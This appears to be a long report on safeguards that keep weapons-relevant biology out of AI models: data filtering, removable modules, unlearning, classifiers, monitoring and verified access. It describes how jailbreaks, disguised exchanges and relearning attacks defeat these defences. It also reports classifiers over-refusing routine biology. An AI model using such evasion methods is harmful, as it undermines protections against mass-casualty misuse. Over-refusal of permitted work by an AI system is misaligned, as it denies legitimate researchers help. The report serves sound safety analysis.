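O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how it had checked the result. According to Fortune, OpenAI wrote that it had reused GPT-4o's filters for weapons-related text for its open-weight model of August 2025. Other developers filter less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexually explicit or similar material, but leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future.

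In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, publicly explained why the company had decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted the main argument for filtering, that a model that truly lacked the knowledge could not reveal it, even to someone who had bypassed its other safeguards or stolen its weights. Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity.

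Wei reported that when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the models' abilities in those fields changed relatively little. O'Brien answered that outsiders could not judge this without seeing the experiments. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, and whether it had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones from the same field, which in O'Brien's experience prevents most of the damage to ordinary knowledge. O'Brien also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

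These are reasonable questions, but O'Brien's own results don't refute Wei. The word search in *Deep Ignorance* discarded more than 8% of all documents, many of them harmless, so it was not a narrow filter. The team also released a model trained with a much narrower filter, which removed under 1% of web documents, but left that model out of the main tests. Chen and colleagues' filter preserved two thirds of the model's small advantage over guessing. Wei's claim about narrow filters is plausible, but no public experiment has tested it on a leading model.

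A large company could afford such an experiment. Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about five days to train on 128 high-end chips. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this", but that they keep the details of their training secret.

Wei also expected that an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and was not convinced that the lower risk would justify the loss to science, but said that more research might have made further progress. O'Brien responded that a model can apparently lose most of the hazardous material in WMDP and keep a college-level understanding of biology.

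College-level biology tests don't address Wei's concern, however, because the people most likely to suffer are researchers, and no study has tested a filtered model on research-level work. The evidence suggests that filtering does weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring fields. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine also made correct answers to biology questions less likely, though the effect was only about a third as large as for medical questions. Other subjects hardly changed. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of the training text, far more than O'Brien and colleagues, so a developer with a narrower target should do less damage.

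Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because each trained model has one fixed set of abilities. It adds that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. O'Brien thinks the loss to science depends on who uses the model. If only a few scientists need the dual-use knowledge, the developer could train a second version for them and give everyone else the filtered one.

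Finally, Wei argued that models increasingly do their own research, so even a broad filter may become less useful as they improve. Anthropic had also tried filtering out this kind of data but considered the protection insufficient. The test with abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* supports Wei's point, and O'Brien and colleagues had also concluded that filtering needs other defences alongside it.

Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it seems, because they were considering different products. Wei was choosing safeguards for a hosted model, where Anthropic can keep its classifiers running and up to date. O'Brien was mainly concerned with open-weight models, where keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights may be the only lasting barrier.

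### If classifiers are needed anyway

Wei's point about search suggests a broader argument that filtering training data adds nothing. Even if a filter worked perfectly, the model could still find hazardous documents online, so the developer would need classifiers to stop it from passing on what it found. Those classifiers would also block the same information when it came from the model's memory.

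The argument works only if the classifiers are close to perfect. When a classifier misses a request, an unfiltered model can answer from memory, while a filtered model has to get the information from another source. This gives little protection if the information comes up in an ordinary web search, but more if it is scattered across obscure papers or kept under access controls like those that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. A developer would therefore gain most by filtering material that is also hard to find, but researchers did not select documents by that criterion in the published experiments.

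Reading a document is also different from knowing a field. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* had their answers in the abstract, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find such information without a model. This fits the earlier finding that novices given the key virology paper did about as well without a model as with one. It would be more worrying if a filtered model could combine many papers, notice where they conflict and adapt the result to a particular laboratory, but nobody has published a test of how well one does this. Current models can carry out long research tasks, so a 7-billion-parameter model's success with a single abstract probably understates the problem.

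Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could make classifiers more effective, because a model without the background knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, giving a classifier more text to examine. This is plausible but untested, and there is some evidence that retrieved text makes answers harder to classify. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested a classifier on the answers of eight models. When the models searched the web as agents, the classifier cut the rate of successful harmful requests from 46% to 5%, but it also wrongly flagged 21–25% of harmless answers, compared with 7–9% when the models had no access to retrieved text.

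The argument also holds only when a classifier is present, so it does not apply to open-weight models or to a hosted model whose weights someone has stolen.

For a hosted model, filtering is worthwhile if the knowledge is hard to retrieve and few legitimate users need it. Catastrophe Avoidance, the narrowest BioTIER category, comes closest to meeting both conditions. Filtering it out would require less than 1% more computing if the figure from *Deep Ignorance* holds, and would probably remove little useful science. Wei's doubts about narrow filters also apply here, so a developer should measure how much ability the filter removes before relying on it.

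## Making one model in two versions, with and without the knowledge

Filtering dual-use research out of the training data takes it away from everyone, including the virologists who need it. A developer can avoid this by making a public version of the model without the knowledge and a full version for users who have passed an access check. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so someone who gets past Fable's classifiers reaches the knowledge that Mythos offers openly. If the public version lacked that knowledge, getting past its classifiers would reveal much less.

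Training two models from scratch would double the largest cost of building a model. Researchers have studied three cheaper methods: adding the hazardous knowledge late in training, confining it to a removable part of the weights, and removing it after training.

### Branching from a filtered model

O'Brien suggested the first route in the exchange with Wei. The developer trains a model on filtered data and copies the weights late in training. One copy goes through ordinary post-training and becomes the public assistant. O'Brien expected this version to suit more than 99% of users, perhaps up to the level of a first-year doctoral student. The other copy continues training on the documents the filter removed, then goes through its own post-training. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, may use it.

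Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested branching alongside a method of their own. Most of the team work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic. They trained a base model of 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, but left out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. They copied the model once for each subject and trained each copy on its subject, mixed with four times as much ordinary text so that it would not forget what it had already learned. At those proportions, training a copy takes a little over 1% as much text as training the base model. The copies performed about as well as models that had trained on the subject from the start.

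A lighter form of branching leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the filtered model exactly. Roland and colleagues found that adapters performed about as well as separately trained models, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. But each subject made up only about 0.25% of the training text, and they warn that adapters may be too small to absorb much more. A leading developer that filtered out a whole field would need to add back far more than that.

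Branching deliberately undoes a filter, so if it is cheap for the developer, it may also be cheap for an attacker who has the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that a protein model with 3 billion parameters, trained without viral proteins, regained its performance on them after at most 20 hours of further training on one high-end chip, for less than $80. The developer's main advantage is that it already has every document its filter removed, while an attacker must collect substitute data. This is easy when the data are protein sequences in a public database, but harder when the knowledge is scattered across obscure papers.

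### Confining the knowledge to a removable module

The second route trains the model on everything but controls where in the weights each subject is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique. After each passage of text, training calculates an adjustment, called a gradient, for every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments depending on the text, so that virology text, for example, changes only the weights reserved for virology.

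Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed just 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of artificial neurons. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, and its predictions of ordinary web text worsened more than its predictions of virology papers. Brief retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. After the team also retrained the model on two virology papers, its error on virology was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

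Later methods prepare the model for the deletion while it trains. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. They treated three groups of articles differently:

| Articles | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
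| Labelled as another subject | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The shared weights are often used alone during training, so they don't come to depend on the biology weights. After training, the developer sets the biology weights to zero.

Roland and colleagues instead add a separate module for each subject, a tenth as wide as the block beside it. Virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half the time. Ordinary text always updates the shared weights. In a fifth of cases, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and updated, so that the model works well with or without its modules.

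### What deletion removes

Both teams measure a model's ability in a subject by how much of an ordinary model's training it takes to reach the same level. A score of 50% means the model predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model would after half its training. Shilov and colleagues compared deleting the biology weights with two filters, a narrow one that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

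| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the biology weights | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Narrow filter | about 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | about 4% | 33% | 115% |

Deletion removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter. It also removed much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the narrow filter did, though less than the broad one. The filtered models score above 100% on other subjects because they trained on more text on those subjects in place of what the filter had removed.

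The full version also matters because approved scientists would depend on it. With the biology weights still in place, the model reached only 15% in biology, because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. When the team enlarged the reserved part and let some shared weights learn from biology too, the full version reached 70%. Deletion then lowered the score to 12%, so the change improved the full version but made the removal less thorough.

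Roland and colleagues largely solved the problem of the weak full version. In one run with 200 million parameters, the model scored 111% on the specialist subjects with the relevant module and 69% without it, while its score on ordinary text stayed at 99%. The 69% is not comparable with the 1% in the table, because the two papers calculate the share differently and use very different training text. The separately filtered models are a fairer comparison. At 800 million parameters, deleting modules removed knowledge of the specialist subjects about as well as never training on them.

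The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modular model stayed close to the filtered one at every size, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and a change in procedure at 5 billion parameters made the version with virology look unusually good.

All these results measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, and Roland and colleagues did not run such a test. Deleting a module may well stop a capable model from answering hazardous questions, but these experiments do not show that it does. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

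### Documents that the labels miss

A model learns as much from a document that a filter misses as from any other. Such misses matter less when the knowledge is kept in a removable module. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving some weights for Spanish but leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the shared weights. The leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

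Roland and colleagues trained a model of 400 million parameters with the labels removed from half of its training text. Deleting the modules lowered performance on the specialist subjects to 60%, while a filter that kept all the unlabelled text left it at 85%. The modular model was slightly worse on ordinary text, at 96% compared with 99%.

Cloud and colleagues call the likely cause absorption. Once a module has learned virology from labelled documents, it also helps to predict unlabelled virology text. That leaves less error for the shared weights to correct, so they learn less from that text. In an earlier test, the team routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal signals. Related words, including "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position even though the team hadn't routed them.

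Absorption works on documents whose subject is unknown, but not on those the developer has confidently labelled as ordinary, because the modules are mostly switched off for these. The developer therefore has to leave doubtful documents unlabelled. The unlabelled documents in these tests were a random sample, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents that look different from those it catches, and a module might absorb these less well. Labelling a harmless paper as hazardous is a less serious mistake than under filtering, because approved users would still have access to the knowledge in it.

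Developers can separate knowledge into a module only if they can label it, and the experiments so far separate whole fields. Moving all of virology into a module would also keep much ordinary science from the public. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) aims to let a developer remove what a model learned from a single document while keeping what it learned about the same subject from others. This would work better for hazards that depend on a few specific findings than for those that depend on general laboratory skill.

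### Removing the knowledge after training

The third route starts with an ordinary model that has learned the hazardous knowledge along with everything else. The developer keeps the original for approved users and makes a public copy by unlearning. One method scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous text, and another trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in such text. Both also train on ordinary text to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. Unlearning works on an existing model and takes at most a few thousand training steps.

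Unlearning is usually easy to reverse. In the Wikipedia experiment, an unlearned model regained its biology knowledge after 50 steps of further training. The model with its biology weights deleted needed 350 steps, the same as the one trained with the broad filter. Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small model trained on children's stories. Unlearning lowered performance on the chosen topics to 84%, and a little further training brought it back to 98%. When modules were deleted instead, further training raised performance only from 77% to 86%.

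This is probably because unlearning changes how the model responds without removing the structures that store the knowledge. These are spread through the weights, and researchers still cannot locate them precisely. A small change can be enough to make the answers wrong, and further training only has to reverse that change. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test by Deeb and Roger that supports this explanation. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, where accuracy returned to about 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining text did not contain the tested facts, the models must still have held them.

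Recent methods make reversal harder. A 2025 method that Shilov and colleagues describe borrows the idea of a module. It adds new neurons to a finished model, moves the unwanted knowledge into them, and then deletes them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a way to prepare the weights to resist relearning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a standard unlearning method lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 26%, about the level of guessing, but retraining on 60 samples raised it to 63%. With the extra preparation, accuracy after the same retraining was only 36%.

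An attack using sixty samples is very small, however. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods against retraining on the full collection of WMDP biology papers. None of the methods prevented the retraining once the researchers had tried enough settings for it. A defence that looks strong against an attack may therefore look that way only because the attack was poorly tuned.

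Users of a hosted model cannot normally retrain it, so unlearning is less fragile there than in an open-weight model. Even so, Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which rewording a question or other prompting tricks brought back the suppressed knowledge.

### The cost of two versions

Roland and colleagues report that training with modules costs a fifth as much as filtering. That figure is for five versions, each of which would need its own training run with filtering. A developer that wants only a public version and a full version would save half by using modules, and nearly as much by branching.

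Modules have a clearer advantage in running costs. Two complete models need separate hardware, and the hardware for the full version may sit idle much of the time if few people are approved to use it. A modular model can serve everyone from one set of shared weights. Four modules also allow 16 combinations, so a virus laboratory could get the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Several modules worked well together in the tests, whereas adapters interfered with one another.

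Additional work could reduce these savings. Branching requires the developer to repeat post-training for each version. With modules, nobody yet knows whether post-training would preserve the separation. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that building modules into a production system would take considerable effort. Whichever approach it chooses, the developer would have to test the safety of every version it offers.

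| | Branching | Removable module | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest published test | 800 million parameters with full copies, 5 billion with adapters | 5 billion parameters | At least 7 billion parameters |
| Training cost | One run on filtered data, plus a short continuation | One run | One run, plus brief further training |
| Precision | As good as the filter; missed documents reach both versions | Tolerates unlabelled documents but can weaken neighbouring subjects | Can spare ordinary knowledge but tends to hide the hazardous part |
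| Models to maintain | Two, or one with an adapter | One, with modules switched on or off | Two |
| Effort to restore the public version | Same as for any filtered model | About the same as for a filtered model | Usually little |

### If the full version leaks

A thief who steals the full version gets all its knowledge whichever route the developer used, but the routes differ in how many computers hold that knowledge. With branching, the full version is a separate model, which the developer can keep on a few closely guarded machines. A thief who stole the public version would get only a filtered model.

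Modules lose this advantage if the same machines serve both groups of users. Every machine would then hold the knowledge, with only a software setting to keep it from the public, and a thief could change that setting. The developer could delete the modules from the public machines, but it would then have to run the full version separately and lose some of the saving. With unlearning, a thief could probably restore the knowledge even to the public copy, using a small amount of relevant text.

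A developer can limit the damage from theft by filtering the Catastrophe Avoidance material out of both versions, so that the full one adds only dual-use research. Someone who stole the full version would still have to find the most dangerous material elsewhere.

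## Blocking answers while the model runs

A developer that hosts its model can leave dual-use knowledge in the weights and use classifiers to keep it from the public. Anthropic does this with Fable and has published unusually detailed accounts of how it builds such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. Jerry Wei, who explained why Anthropic does not rely on filtering, is a main author of both papers.

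### From written rules to a working classifier

The developer starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow. In one example for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusals because it shows the classifier which related content is acceptable.

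A language model then writes the training examples. Sharma and colleagues used one that had not learned to refuse, and had it write requests covering every rule, with both harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised some the way attackers do. They also added harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms.

The classifier is a language model, usually smaller than the one it protects. It learns from the labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most attacks while staying within set limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a collection of ordinary conversations by no more than half a percentage point.

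These choices greatly affect how much traffic is refused. The team designed its first prototype to be as hard to defeat as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. For the next version, they expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used more varied training examples. The new version added 0.38 percentage points to the share of traffic refused when its rules covered only chemical weapons. It wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic under the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

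The last step is testing. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. A novice needs many correct answers in a row, so a method that works only occasionally is of limited use. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each answer would get ten out of ten only 0.6% of the time. That calculation overstates the protection, because a persistent attacker can try again.

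In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the improved classifiers blocked more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for a model that relied on refusal training alone. Human testers had already spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten of the team's questions. None of their 113 reports achieved this, even when the answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to succeed only because a fault in the surrounding software released some text after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one universal jailbreak emerged from a bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws.

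### Reading the request, the answer or both

An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore start reading immediately. But one brief spike above the threshold also ends a harmless answer, so the later stages of training evaluate the classifier on its highest estimate so far.

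The two classifiers work better together. On a sample of prompts from the human testing, a model with refusal training gave a harmful answer about 14% of the time. Adding an input classifier reduced that rate to 2%, and adding both reduced it to 0.5%.

Even so, Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could disguise an exchange so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful by itself. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing.

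Disguising an exchange also tends to make the model's answers worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one disguise and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two disguises worrying, because it suggests that attackers could develop others that reduce accuracy less.

### Cascades and probes

Running a large classifier on every exchange uses most of the computing on harmless conversations. A cascade avoids this by screening every exchange with a classifier that needs little computing and passing only suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't block anyone, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, credits the idea to a 2001 method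 for finding objects in images. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage looks for high-risk subjects, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks.

Of the possible first stages, a probe takes the least compute because it reuses numbers that the model calculates anyway. The model produces thousands of these numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

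Probes are hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. The team so focused training on the passages where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger the probe.

The resulting probe stopped almost as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a serious drawback in biology. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. The score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

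| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computing. The first generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, while the final system adds about 1%. The evidence that the final system is also harder to defeat is weaker, because it rests on a single serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

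Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38% in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so much of the drop must have come from something other than the new architecture. The rate is also a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or biology. If biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, a rate of 0.05% would mean the system refused one biology request in 20.

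### Claude Fable 5

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers would use the model for risky research, and that models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the way the outer shell of a gene-therapy virus assembles. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

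Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology and most chemistry blocked. Anthropic considered the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 far better for users than a refusal. A fallback suits cases like this, where the developer mainly worries about what the newest model adds.

Early data showed that the safeguards for all subjects combined, including cybersecurity, affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist could have encountered them in nearly every session. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that some sessions stopped partway through a task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. One user complained that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

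The over-blocking was partly deliberate, because Anthropic had given the classifier a wide safety margin around dual-use work. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Releasing the model sooner gave other users earlier access but left biologists to deal with the over-blocking.

Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 on 12 June, citing the US government, and restored it on 1 July, according to Lutkus (2026) in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance*.

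Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The resulting 7 August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% and allowed clinicians to get more help from Fable.

In August, Anthropic presented the 85% figure as a reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but its later *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a reduction in false alarms on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The August announcement says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. It gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain in precision reduced safety.

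Dual-use work, including molecular design, stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1, released at the end of August, still sent life-science research and development to Opus models, although Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity classifiers enough to cut interruptions for programmers by about 60%.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Outside the restricted subjects, the classifiers seem to interfere little with scientific work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards. But this benchmark tests science in general, and the virologist with the inconsistent measurements would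 probably still get an answer from a weaker model five months after the first launch.

### Ready-made classifiers

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add a ready-made classifier instead of training one. For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the bioinformatics company LatchBio tested six of these classifiers on 33 biology tasks with a concealed or indirect biosecurity risk and 40 routine research tasks, each supplied with its data files. Each classifier assessed every task three times, and LatchBio used the majority result.

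None of the classifiers offered useful protection. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but blocked 55% of the routine work. Nemotron blocked only 12% of the routine work but caught only 9% of the threats. Llama Guard 4 also had the highest overall accuracy, at 58%, but allowing everything would have scored 55% on this set.

Shieldstral, a new classifier from the French developer Mistral, produces a score and lets the user choose the threshold. No threshold helped, because Shieldstral tended to score threats as less dangerous than routine tasks. Given one of each at random, it rated the threat as more dangerous only 41% of the time.

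The classifiers seem to have reacted to alarming names instead of the work itself. Four of the six blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola, and five blocked a project to control malaria by genetically altering mosquitoes. The reasons they gave were often clearly wrong, and one classified the malaria project as sexual content. Llama Guard 4 has a category for weapons of mass destruction, but applied it 34 times to routine tasks and only three times to threats. It blocked most of the threats it caught because it mistook them for misuse of computer code.

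LatchBio's sample is small, and most of these classifiers were built for general safety problems such as hate speech or violence. Some of the tasks also included long genetic sequences, which made one classifier produce repetitive nonsense. The results therefore don't apply to classifiers that developers train specifically on biology. However, LatchBio had earlier found that the hosted models of four leading developers also tended to refuse routine requests more often than risky ones.

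The test suggests that written rules are not enough by themselves. LatchBio gave Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard an explicit biosecurity policy, and each still missed at least three quarters of the threats. The OpenAI classifier writes out its reasoning, which usually covered the right issue, dual use, before concluding that the request was legitimate. Anthropic's method starts with rules but uses them to generate a large number of examples, and the classifier learns much of its task from those examples.

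### Judging the text but not the person

Developers can update classifiers quickly, as the August rewrite showed. Classifiers also cover both retrieved knowledge and knowledge stored in the model's weights, although the tests in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* suggest that retrieval causes more false alarms. Both advantages last only while the developer runs the model.

Better training can separate a patient's question about flu symptoms from a question about engineering a flu virus, which is roughly what the August update achieved. But when a virologist and an attacker ask the same dual-use question, training cannot separate the two requests. The developer has to answer both, block both, or use information that is not in the text.

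### Patterns across conversations and accounts

Some of that information is in the user's other questions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example from cybersecurity in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A person might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be routine, but together they look more like preparation for an attack. Someone could spread a biological project over separate conversations in the same way, with each question resembling ordinary research.

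Monitoring can also reveal repeated attempts to defeat a classifier. If a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and someone makes 100 attempts with independent outcomes, there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through. But the attempts would set off about 99 alarms, and a system that counts alarms per account could suspend the account long before the hundredth attempt.

Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers support that caution. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

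Other patterns appear only across accounts. An attacker may divide the work among several accounts or use someone else's. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse has involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to spot without knowing how the account is normally used. Stored conversations can also help legitimate users by letting the developer find and correct false alarms.

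Monitoring cannot stop an answer the model has already given, so it is a poor defence against an expert who needs one missing fact. It works best against people who need help for days or weeks, which probably includes most novices.

### Customers who want no data kept

A developer can compare conversations over time only if someone stores them. Many businesses had bought access to models under zero data retention, which means the developer deletes each request and answer after processing it. Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability, and began keeping their traffic for 30 days. The company already stored consumers' conversations, so little changed for them.

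Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company also promises not to train models on the data.

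Storage itself was the problem for some customers. Lutkus warned lawyers, healthcare providers and financial firms to consider the new policy before giving Fable another sensitive document. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar policies, but called it "essential" for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

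OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations and send OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, but not the text. OpenAI can act on that information, and the customer can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

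Within weeks, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. The records can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological or cyber capabilities. Alerts go to the customer, whose staff interpret them.

This arrangement makes sense for a bank, which has trained investigators and a strong interest in catching a rogue employee. It works less well when the customer itself is malicious, since a front company would be reviewing alerts about itself. Linking an attacker's activity across organisations may also be harder when each keeps its own records. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the system only to eligible customers, who remain subject to its enforcement rules.

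Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use Fable 5.2 in their internal applications with zero retention. The real-time classifiers still check each of their exchanges, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to search for patterns.

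## Giving verified users more

Through verified access, a developer learns who is asking, which organisation they work for and what they say the answer is for, none of which the request itself contains. OpenAI and Anthropic both run verified access programmes. In biology they mostly approve organisations, not individuals, so the virologist with the inconsistent measurements would have to persuade an employer to apply.

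### An application from start to finish

OpenAI has published its application form and contract for biology access in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Approved organisations can use the company's mainline models, the general-purpose ones behind ChatGPT, for life sciences work.

The virologist's institute would first choose someone to submit the form. That person must be able to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the institute's behalf. OpenAI can ask for further documents before approving the application and at any time afterwards.

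The institute must also state a research purpose that fits its mission. Measuring how much virus a sample contains, for example, clearly fits the mission of a virology institute. OpenAI accepts many purposes, including vaccine and drug development, public-health work, bioinformatics, biosafety, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. Approval covers only the activities in the application, so if the virologist's group later moved from measuring a virus to altering it, the institute would have to tell OpenAI.

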